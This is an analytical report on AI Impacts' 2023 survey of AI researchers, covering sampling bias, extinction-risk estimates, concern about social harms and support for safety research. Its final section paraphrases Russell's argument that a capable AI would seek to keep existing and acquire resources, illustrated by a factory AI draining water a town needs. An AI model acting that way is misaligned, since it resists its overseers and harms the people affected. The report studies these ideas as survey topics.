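# What AI researchers said about extinction risk, social harms and safety research in AI Impacts' 2023 survey

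## Who answered the survey, and do they represent AI researchers?

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues answered a survey about the future of their field. Their median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% on three of four questions and 10% on the fourth. Of those asked about research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, 70% thought society should give it higher priority.

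People quote these results as the views of "AI researchers". Whether that is fair depends on who replied and whether those who didn't would have answered differently.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey. Katja Grace, the group's co-founder and lead researcher according to TIME's *Katja Grace*, has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions hardly change between rounds, so the answers are comparable over time. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the full account of the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025. Grace, Stewart and colleagues had published most of the figures in a preprint of the same title in January 2024.

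Several questions use the survey's own term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). HLMI exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, even if no one adopts it.

Most of the results are medians. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers, so a few very high answers can raise it a lot. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. The answers on extinction are lopsided in roughly this way, so a median of 5% doesn't show that researchers agreed on 5%.

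Framing effects and participation bias matter throughout this report. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded or presented, and the ESPAI has a large one. Respondents who named the year by which HLMI would have an even chance of existing gave a combined forecast of 17 years, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed future years implied 34 years. Participation bias arises when the people who answer a survey hold different views from the people who don't.

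### How AI Impacts found its respondents

Grace's team began with everyone who had published in 2022 in any of six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. The team identified about 21,800 people, found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them, and shuffled the list (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). It offered the first 1,003 people $50 for taking part and offered the next 1,003 no payment. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid pilot group.

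The main mailing went out on 15 October, followed by reminders, and the survey closed on 24 October. Of the 20,066 addresses, 1,607 failed, leaving 18,459 working ones. The survey received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses, counting anyone who answered at least one question. The median respondent took an estimated 16 minutes.

The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It included some of the authors' names and affiliations and links to earlier rounds of the survey, so recipients who looked into these could have learned more.

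"AI researcher" here therefore means someone with a paper at one of six selective venues in a single year. This mostly excludes engineers who build AI systems and don't publish. The choice of venue seems to matter little within that population. The 2022 round covered only NeurIPS and ICML, with 738 respondents. Grace and colleagues compared authors from those two conferences with authors from the four added venues and found similar opinions.

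Many results have far fewer than 2,778 answers because the team, to fit many questions into 15 minutes, showed most of them only to a random subset of respondents. Some readers have wrongly concluded that most people skipped the uncomfortable questions. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and even the most-skipped one, about when the job of AI researcher could be automated, got answers from 90%. The three versions of the extinction question got 1,321, 661 and 655 answers. Nobody saw more than one version, so these add up to 2,637 people, or 95% of all respondents. A separate question about HLMI's overall effect on humanity went to everyone and got 2,704 answers.

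Using a random subset makes estimates for the whole group less precise but does not bias them. With 655 answers, the margin of error for a share near one half is about four percentage points.

### Did worried researchers answer more readily?

A response rate of 15% is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for mailing lists of more than 20,000 people was about 10%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defended the method in October 2025, Grace adds that a recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a 4% response rate. Still, 85% of the people invited did not respond. If people who worry about AI are more likely to respond, the results will overstate how worried researchers are.

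One version of this objection is that people started the survey, saw the questions about extinction, and left in disgust. This can't have had a major effect, since 95% of respondents reached the end. Grace also works out the worst case, in which the the people who dropped out were the least worried. If the five least worried of 100 people drop out, the true median, around the 50th person counting up from the least worried, becomes about the 45th of the 95 who remain. Grace rounds this to the 47.5th percentile of the recorded answers. For the extinction questions, which come late in the survey, she also assumes that the least worried 5% of those who got that far skipped the question, which moves the true median to about the 45th percentile. The recorded answer at both percentiles is still 5%.

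The bound holds for the people it covers, but it leaves out the 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. On the overall-impact question, 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance. If all 492 would have done the same, that share would rise to 51% and the median would fall just below 5%. That is a strong assumption, because people close surveys for many reasons. Grace points out that these visitors could see at most three pages before having to answer something, and that only the third mentions extinction.

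Still, some people do decline because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and then refused, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many of them are written from the perspective of people who already believe in an existential threat. In 2024 Grace's team gave people who didn't want to take part a link for explaining why. Twelve out of tens of thousands used it, and two of those wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present ones. Twelve answers are too few to estimate how common such refusals are, but they confirm that Dietterich isn't the only one. Opinions also make some people keener to take part. Grace says that people who work on AI safety are often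 keen on the survey, and a handful wrote in to check that their colleagues had received an invitation.

A worst-case calculation works for the dropouts because few people are missing, so the true median must lie within the range of the recorded answers. It can't account for the 85% who didn't respond, because when more than half of a group is missing, the median could be any value.

Non-respondents would not have to differ much from respondents to lower the median probability of extremely bad outcomes in the overall-impact question. The median for all 18,459 researchers would fall below 5% if about 51% of non-respondents would have answered below 5%, nine points more than the 42% of respondents who did. A fall to 3%, say, would hardly change the conclusion, though. For the median to reach zero, more than half of the non-respondents would have to rule out extremely bad outcomes altogether,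 and at most 36% of respondents did that.

Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common, though they made up only about a tenth of each group. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

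None of these gaps obviously inflates the risk figures. The median extinction estimate was 5% among respondents from both industry and academia. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but there were too few of them to change the overall results much. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher extinction estimates than others, so their underrepresentation should bias the result downwards. However, the comparison covers only careers and demographics, so it can't show whether respondents held different opinions about AI risk from non-respondents with similar backgrounds.

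Only 10.3% of respondents said that they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, an answer the survey described as having a particular interest in the subject. Grace treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who belong to the AI safety community, which is reasonable. Many of the others had also thought about the subject. The next answer down, "a lot", meant having thought enough to have views of one's own, and 1,113 people, about two in five respondents, chose one of these two answers.

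The best evidence against selection bias comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject, and who could at most recall it coming up in conversation a few times. Their median answer on the extinction questions was also 5%. It's hard to believe that many of them took part because they were alarmed, or that many like-minded colleagues stayed away in protest. Their answers may be poorly informed, but that affects the accuracy of the answers rather than who chose to respond.

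The result doesn't seem to have been driven by researchers recognising who ran the survey, either. In 2022 Grace varied the logos and affiliations on invitations, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. She saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment. The median for extremely bad outcomes was the same 5% in 2016, when AI Impacts was almost unknown.

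So campaigners cannot have dominated the responses, but the sample could still be moderately skewed, in an uncertain direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

### Seniority, region and prior thought

Senior researchers were less likely to respond, which could skew the results if their views differ. The table shows the share of each group who gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes of HLMI (the survey's example was human extinction).

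| Group | Gave at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

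Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority made little difference. That is right for citations, but the share of respondents answering 5% or above falls steadily with time in the field. Only 48% of the longest-serving group gave such an answer, so that group's median must be below 5%. The paper doesn't give group sizes for these figures, but in its breakdown of HLMI forecasts by time in the field, the four groups have between 36 and 65 people each. If the groups here are similar in size, a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance.

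Region made more difference on the extinction questions. The median answer was 10% among respondents with a first degree from Asia, against 5% among those from North America and Europe. The group with Asian degrees also expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. On the overall-impact question, however, every region's median for extremely bad outcomes was 5%.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how answers varied with prior thought about the subject. An appendix table reports that 34% of the 621 respondents who had thought little about it put more than 10% on extremely bad outcomes of HLMI, compared with 71% of the 1,113 who had thought a lot. The second group's median must therefore be above 10%, but the next table gives a median of 5% for respondents who had "thought more". The figures for extremely good outcomes also conflict. Only 41% of the people who had thought a lot are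 reported as giving these more than 10%, so their median should be no higher than 10%, but the reported median is 15%.

The totals aren't believable either. Taken at face value, the two percentages for bad outcomes mean that about 1,000 people gave such outcomes a 10% or greater chance. Only about 1,030 people in the whole sample did so. That leaves about two dozen among the remaining 970 or so respondents, who had given the matter a moderate amount of thought.

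Swapping the 41% and the 71% would resolve most of these conflicts. Both medians for people who had thought a lot would become possible, and the middle group's share would be about 37%, between the 34% and 41% of its neighbours. One mismatch would remain, because 68% of the people who had thought little reportedly gave extremely good outcomes more than a 10% chance, but the printed median for that group is exactly 10%. Those figures would be consistent if "greater than 10%" in the table means 10% or more, and the paper does use the two interchangeably in its results on extinction. The most likely explanation for the larger conflict is that somebody transposed two cells. The preprint by Grace and colleagues has the same conflicting figures, so the error would date back to at least January 2024. Grace later wrote for AI Impacts that people who had thought more gave "similar and somewhat higher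 numbers", which fits 41% against 34% but not 71%. The transposition is an inference, and the anonymised answers, which the team has posted online, would settle it.

The correction matters for participation bias because even a modest surplus of engaged people would have raised the results considerably at 71%, but would barely affect them at 41%. A smaller difference remains on the extinction questions, where the median was 9% for people who had thought a lot and 5% for people who had thought little.

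### Funding and the 2024 round

The journal paper lists two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which also support work on reducing risks from AI. The preprint lists only Open Philanthropy. Grace rejects the suspicion that the survey serves its funders' views, saying that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. Much of the budget went to paying respondents, and she finds it absurd to suppose that the team would spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to introduce some.

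This is a convincing reply to the charge that the answers were rigged, and the team also registered its analysis plan in advance and released the data. But the reply doesn't address Dietterich's complaint about the choice of questions, because a group that worries about extinction will ask about it regardless of who funds the survey.

The 2024 round could show whether the pattern held a year later, but its results still appear to be unpublished. In July 2025 Grace told a reader, in a comment under AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that they "should be out soon". The FAQ of October 2025 still listed them as "coming soon", and a commenter later asked beneath it where they were.

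## How likely did respondents think extinction or something as bad was?

Grace's team asked about the worst outcomes of AI in four ways. In the one question that went to everyone, respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

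Near the end of the survey, each respondent also saw one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The general version asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (an extinction-level outcome, for short). The second asked how likely human inability to control future advanced AI systems is to cause the same outcome. The third added "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

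| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction-level outcome from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction-level outcome from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction-level outcome from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

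The means for the direct questions come from AI Impacts, and most of the other figures come from Grace and colleagues, who are inconsistent about the last column. In their results section, they report that 41% to 51% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance, but in the abstract and an appendix chart they use "10% or higher". Only "10% or higher" can be right for the question about control, because the median answer was 10%, so at most half of the answers can be above 10%, and the reported share is 51%.

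### What a median of 5% means

The 5% is the median probability that researchers gave, though it is often misread as the share of them who expect AI to wipe out humanity. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.4%, both almost the same as for the general question. Four of the ten give at least 10%, one thinks the outcome is more likely than not, and one rules it out.

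On the general question, fewer than 30% of respondents can have put the chance of extinction or something as bad at 50% or more, given that 47% answered 10% or more and the mean was 16.2%. The true share could be much lower.

### Answers that don't fit together

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause an extinction-level outcome. People could also use AI to build weapons, for example. So loss of control can't be more likely to cause such an outcome than all the causes together, yet respondents' median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for all causes.

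Nobody saw both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the groups were random, so estimates on the general question should have been at least as high as those on the narrower question about control. The groups differed less than the medians suggest. On the general question, the median was 5% and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, so at most about 3% gave an answer in between. On the question about control, 51% gave at least 10%. Because so few answers fell between 5% and 10%, this small difference was enough to move the median from one to the other.

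A difference of four percentage points between samples of this size could be chance, but the effect is probably real, because the 2022 round produced the same two medians from far fewer answers (149 and 162). The most likely explanation is that naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine, and people judge things they can easily imagine to be more probable. The 100-year limit, by contrast, lowered the share giving at least 10%, as it should, and lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%. The small drop in the mean suggests that respondents placed most of the risk within the next century.

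The question about HLMI's overall impact produced the lowest mean, 9%, compared with about 17% for the direct questions. This is odd, because it is the only question for which respondents had to assume HLMI, and "extremely bad" could include disasters short of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The gap doesn't come from surveying different people, since nearly everyone answered both this question and one of the direct ones.

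The format probably explains much of this. Someone without a firm opinion may answer close to 50% when asked whether a single thing will happen, and close to 20% each when given five possibilities. The five answers also have to add up to 100%, so a respondent who would give extinction 40% in a question of its own has to notice that this leaves only 60% for everything else. Some respondents may also have counted futures as "on balance bad" that they would call severe disempowerment in a direct question. The median was 5% in both formats, so dividing up 100% seems mainly to have reduced the number of very high answers. The results don't show which format comes closer to what researchers believe.

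### Optimists who see a risk of catastrophe

On average, respondents gave the two good outcomes of HLMI a combined 52% chance and the two bad ones 27%, and 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad. But 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. They make up about a third of all respondents and more than half of those who gave extremely bad outcomes 5% or more.

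Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. Of all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so many researchers could be counted as both "worried" and "hopeful".

The median probability respondents gave to extremely good outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both 2022 and 2023, while the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in all three surveys. From 2022 to 2023, the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave them at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

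The drop is surprising, since ChatGPT and two widely signed open letters about AI's dangers came out between the two rounds. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, a ten-point drop is hard to explain by chance. The four added venues don't seem to explain it either, because their authors held similar opinions to the others. The completion rate might matter, since only 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. More unworried people may have dropped out in 2022, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

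### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Dietterich, who declined to take part, objects in particular to the assumption that HLMI will exist, which not every AI researcher shares. He told Scientific American that almost any result of such questions could support alarming conclusions.

This warning is fair for the question on overall impact, whose 5% applies only if HLMI exists. Quoting that figure without the condition overstates what respondents said. But the three direct questions don't assume that HLMI exists, so a respondent who thinks that HLMI is impossible, and that lesser AI is no threat, can answer 0%. The medians for these questions were still 5% and 10%, and the means were higher than the mean for the overall impact question, so the assumption can't explain why the figures are high.

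It is harder to answer the broader complaint that asking for the probability of extinction invites people to treat it as a serious possibility. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen, what the AI would be capable of or when it would exist. More detail wouldn't necessarily have lowered the estimates, though. Answers were higher when the question named loss of control as the cause, and only slightly lower when it set a 100-year limit.

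Grace replies that at least one survey should find out whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. She also points out in the AI Impacts FAQ that half the respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday harms before seeing any mention of extinction.

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Grace largely accepts this and says readers should treat the answers as rough estimates. She argues that they are still worth collecting because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even rough guesses are enough to refute that.

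### Could 5% stand for a much smaller number?

Most people rarely have to estimate the probability of very unlikely events, so some respondents may have written 5% to mean "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out", when one in a million would have been closer to their view.

The evidence for this worry comes from a public survey run alongside a 2022 forecasting tournament, the subject of Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025). Some college graduates gave the existential risk from AI as a percentage. Others first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were almost a million times smaller. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into roughly one in 20 million.

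Grace gives several reasons for doubting that this undermines the ESPAI:

- Someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5.
- Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or other high figures, which can't all be failed attempts to express a tiny chance.
- As far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once.
- People who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more opportunity to compare it with other rare events, didn't give lower numbers.

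The point about whole numbers is weaker than it looks because it matters only if the problem is rounding. When the public survey asked for percentages, the median for human extinction from any cause was 5%, not 0% or 1%. So people can evidently write 5% in one format when similar people write one in many millions in another. The point about high answers is stronger. Changing the format might move the median a long way, but it's hard to believe that many people who said 50% would otherwise have said one in a million.

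It is unknown whether AI researchers would react like college graduates in general. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, guessed in the comments under its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the effect would be smaller for the tournament's experts, most of whom already had considered views. A reader replied that even a drop of four orders of magnitude would change the picture completely. The experiment also changed the examples and the answer format together, so it can't show which mattered.

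Grace's team could test this by giving the odds format to a random subset of respondents, as it already does with other wording variations. Without such a test, the finding that 41% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more on the direct questions is more reliable than the exact median.

### How much of the 5% is literal extinction?

None of the four questions was about human extinction alone, although headlines in January 2024, when the preprint came out, reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Extinction-level outcomes also included people surviving but permanently losing all control over their future, and "extremely bad" is an even vaguer category.

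Grace counts the question's broad wording among the survey's limitations. She chose it to cover anything that would effectively be the end of humanity, but she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability respondents gave. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction.

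Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents imagined were extinction-level ones, because the answers to the two kinds of question were close. This is weak evidence, since the medians were close but the means weren't. It also doesn't show how respondents split the probability between extinction and disempowerment.

People read "disempowerment" in very different ways. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and thought it might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence. A third wondered how much control most people have over their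 lives today.

### What other groups answered

Estimates vary enormously between groups, partly because the questions differ.

| Date | Group | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Machine learning researchers | Extremely bad long-run outcome of HLMI | 2% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
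| 2022 | General experts on existential risk | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| February 2026 | Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
| May–June 2026 | Panel of AI experts | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The 2019 survey is the closest thing to an independent check on the ESPAI. A different team wrote to 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, received 524 responses, and used the same five outcomes. The median for extremely bad outcomes was less than half of the 5% in the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI surveys. Both figures are in the low single digits, but the difference suggests that the field's median is not fixed at 5%.

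Some other surveys of researchers didn't ask for probabilities. In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Among 216 computer science professors in 2023, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI will lead.

The 88 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about events within two years, but it is unclear how far that skill carries over to questions about 2100. Their median was about an eighth of the AI experts', and Karger and colleagues report that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The experts weren't a neutral sample either, since about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in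 which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The AI experts' median of 3% has a confidence interval from 0.5% to 10%, so it is compatible with the ESPAI's 5%, even though the tournament asked only about extinction.

The summit's 25% comes from 59 people, most of whom presumably attended because they already thought the danger was serious. It shows what people who work on existential risk believe, so it can't serve as an update of the ESPAI.

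The best recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which draws on a standing panel of experts and forecasters. In its slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period at 1% by 2050 in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one, rising to 2% and 10% by 2100.

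Any event that killed everyone within five years would also meet this threshold, so these figures are an upper limit on the panel's estimate for sudden extinction, but not on its estimate for disempowerment, which needn't kill anybody. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe of the same size by 2100. The comparison is loose because the panels differ and the earlier question had no scenarios, but it doesn't suggest that experts have become much more alarmed.

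People have given much higher estimates in 2026, but mostly people who chose to speak up or to attend an event. An audience at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the ESPAI's general question before a public discussion of AI risk, and the median answer was in the 40–60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference between this and the ESPAI's 5% to the self-selected audience, the changed wording and answer format, and more than two years of progress in AI.

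In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers were giving odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more for an AI catastrophe. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two of the highest estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no stated time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Public statements like these can't show what the typical researcher now thinks, because researchers whose estimates are near zero have less reason to announce them.

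## Which harms to society concerned them, and did they want more safety research?

Besides asking about extinction, Grace's team showed 1,345 respondents, about half the sample, eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years. The possible answers were "no concern", "a little concern", "substantial concern" and "extreme concern".

The table shows the share of respondents who chose "substantial" or "extreme". Grace and colleagues report exact figures for six scenarios. The other five all fall between 30% and 71% and are listed by how many people chose "extreme".

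| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers control their populations with AI | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality by benefiting some people disproportionately | 71% |
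| Near-full automation of labour leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| Biased AI makes unjust situations worse, for example through discrimination in hiring | 30–71% |
| A powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | 30–71% |
| People spend more time with AI and less with other humans | 30–71% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions | 30–71% |
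| Near-full automation of labour makes it hard for people to find meaning in their lives | 30–71% |

The scale had nothing between "a little" and "substantial", so people with moderate concern had to choose one or the other, and there is no way to tell which they chose more often. The order of the harms also depends on which answers are counted. If only "extreme" answers count, authoritarian control and inequality both rank above dangerous groups.

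### Why the ranking isn't one of probability

A scenario can deserve concern because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both. Grace and colleagues point out that their data can't show which reason lies behind a rating. Suppose a respondent thinks that deepfakes are certain to spread and will do moderate damage, while an engineered pandemic has a 2% chance of happening and would kill millions. That person could reasonably rate both concerns "extreme". Another respondent with the same beliefs, who cares more about likely harms, might give the pandemic only "a little concern". So the 73% for dangerous groups isn't the share of researchers who expect an attack.

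The thirty-year limit also makes the answers harder to interpret. Two of the scenarios assume near-full automation of labour, and respondents' combined forecast did not reach a 50% chance of full automation of every occupation until 2116. Near-full automation would come earlier, but someone who expects it in 2080 could sincerely answer "no concern". So could someone asked about the two scenarios involving AI with the wrong goals, if they think sufficiently powerful AI is more than thirty years away.

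Those two scenarios rank seventh and tenth by the share of "extreme" answers. A person can give an extinction-level outcome a 5% chance and still think that misinformation, which is already a problem, deserves more concern, so these rankings don't mean that researchers dismiss the danger of losing control of AI.

The same point helps in interpreting a later survey that seems to contradict the ESPAI. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The response rate was 4%. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "our survey suggests not".

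But a researcher who names deepfakes as their biggest worry may have other worries that the answer doesn't show. The two surveys agree more than the title suggests. In the ESPAI, too, false information came at least 15 points ahead of either scenario about AI with the wrong goals.

### Do other people worry because they misunderstand AI?

Researchers were about as concerned about misinformation as the public was. Grace and colleagues cite two polls. In a 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 registered US voters, about 80% considered misinformation an important concern, and in a YouGov survey of 1,000 people, 85% were concerned about deepfakes.

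The comparison is less clear on jobs, because the researchers were asked about economic powerlessness, a much more extreme scenario than unemployment. It seriously concerned 47% of them, while unemployment caused by AI was an important concern for 68% of respondents in the Harris poll and 50% in the YouGov survey. The researchers' lower figure therefore doesn't show that they worried less about jobs.

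In the Harris poll, the third of voters who had tried AI were generally less concerned than the rest. AI researchers, however, were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it.

Even so, 55% of the 671 respondents who were asked said that "people's concerns about future risks from AI" are due to misunderstandings of AI research either "almost entirely" (11%) or "to a large extent" (44%). Another 29% said "somewhat", and 17% said "not much" or "hardly at all". In 2022, 59% chose one of the top two answers.

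The question did not specify whose concerns or which risks it meant. Grace and colleagues suggest that the answers may reflect a view that the general public misunderstands AI. A researcher could worry about surveillance and still think that most people misunderstand AI and fear the wrong things.

The 55% is not the share of researchers who think AI is safe. When asked about HLMI's overall impact, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The 671 people were a random subset, so the two shares should be comparable. They add up to 113%, so at least about one in eight respondents held both views.

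### Support for more safety research

Grace's team defined AI safety research as research aimed mainly at minimising AI's potential risks and not at making AI systems more capable. If a more capable system also happens to be safer, the work behind it doesn't count. Respondents saw several examples:

- making algorithms easier for humans to interpret, for the sake of safety
- research on long-term existential risks from AI
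- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification
- policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits

The team then asked how much society should prioritise this research, relative to how much it currently does. AI Impacts gives the breakdown of the 1,329 answers:

| Priority society should give to AI safety research | Share |
|---|---|
| Much more | 34% |
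| More | 36% |
| About the same | 22% |
| Less | 6% |
| Much less | 2% |

In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have "more" or "much more" priority, outnumbering those who wanted less by almost nine to one. The share was 49% of 167 respondents in 2016 and 68% of 263 in 2022. The rise between 2016 and 2022 is far too large to be chance, but the two-point rise in 2023 could easily be chance.

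Respondents compared the amount of safety research they wanted with the amount being done when they were surveyed, most recently in October 2023, so the 70% figure doesn't show whether researchers think today's effort is enough. The changing baseline also makes the trend harder to interpret. If society was already doing more safety research in 2023 than in 2016, someone whose ideal level hadn't changed would have become less likely to ask for more, and the rise from 49% to 70% would understate how much researchers' ambitions grew. They may have wanted more because AI had become more powerful.

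Some people take "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophes and others take it to mean preventing everyday harms, so the answers might depend on which kind respondents had in mind. To test this, Grace's team added a fifth example, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models, to the list shown to half of the 2023 respondents. The extra example made no difference to the results, so the team combined the two groups.

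Each half had about 665 people, so the test could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but it rules out a large one. The new example therefore can't have greatly distorted the comparison with earlier rounds, when everyone saw only the original four.

The test doesn't show that respondents were thinking of catastrophes, though. Even the shorter list was broad, and its last item, on maximising public benefits, hardly fits the definition. Someone who cares only about interpretability or good policy could have answered "much more". The question also didn't mention what society would have to give up, which makes it easier to favour more research.

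### Russell's argument about getting what you ask for

In another set of questions, respondents weighed work on a single problem against other work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the problem in 2014, and respondents read an excerpt from his argument before answering.

Russell worries about machines becoming very good at making decisions, not about them becoming conscious. By good decisions, he means choosing the actions with the best expected results according to the machine's goals. Those goals may not quite match people's values, which are hard to specify. And a sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources whatever its task is, because both help it succeed.

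The mathematical part of the argument is that a system optimising over *n* variables, with a goal that depends on only *k* of them, will often push the rest to extreme values. As Russell puts it, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Suppose a system runs a factory and its goal is to maximise output. Each thousand litres of river water adds one unit of output, and the system can take up to 100,000 litres a day. The best plan is to take all 100,000, even if a town downstream needs 60,000 of them, because the goal doesn't include the town's needs.

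Of the 1,322 respondents who rated the importance of the alignment problem, 41% called it very important and another 13% put it among the most important problems in the field. Only 14% said that it wasn't important or wasn't a real problem. Most respondents (57%) also thought it was harder than other problems in AI, while 13% thought it was easier.

But respondents disagreed about how valuable it is to work on the problem today compared with other problems in AI, with 31% saying it is more valuable, 39% equally valuable and 30% less valuable. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated the problem as more important, urgent and difficult than those in 2016 did.

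The word "today" may partly explain why people would call a problem very important but not want to put it ahead of others. Russell's argument is about highly advanced AI, and a researcher who expects such systems in the 2040s might prefer to wait until it is clearer what they will look like. The difficulty matters too, because a year of work on a very hard problem may achieve less than a year on an easier one. Many respondents presumably also think their own field is important.

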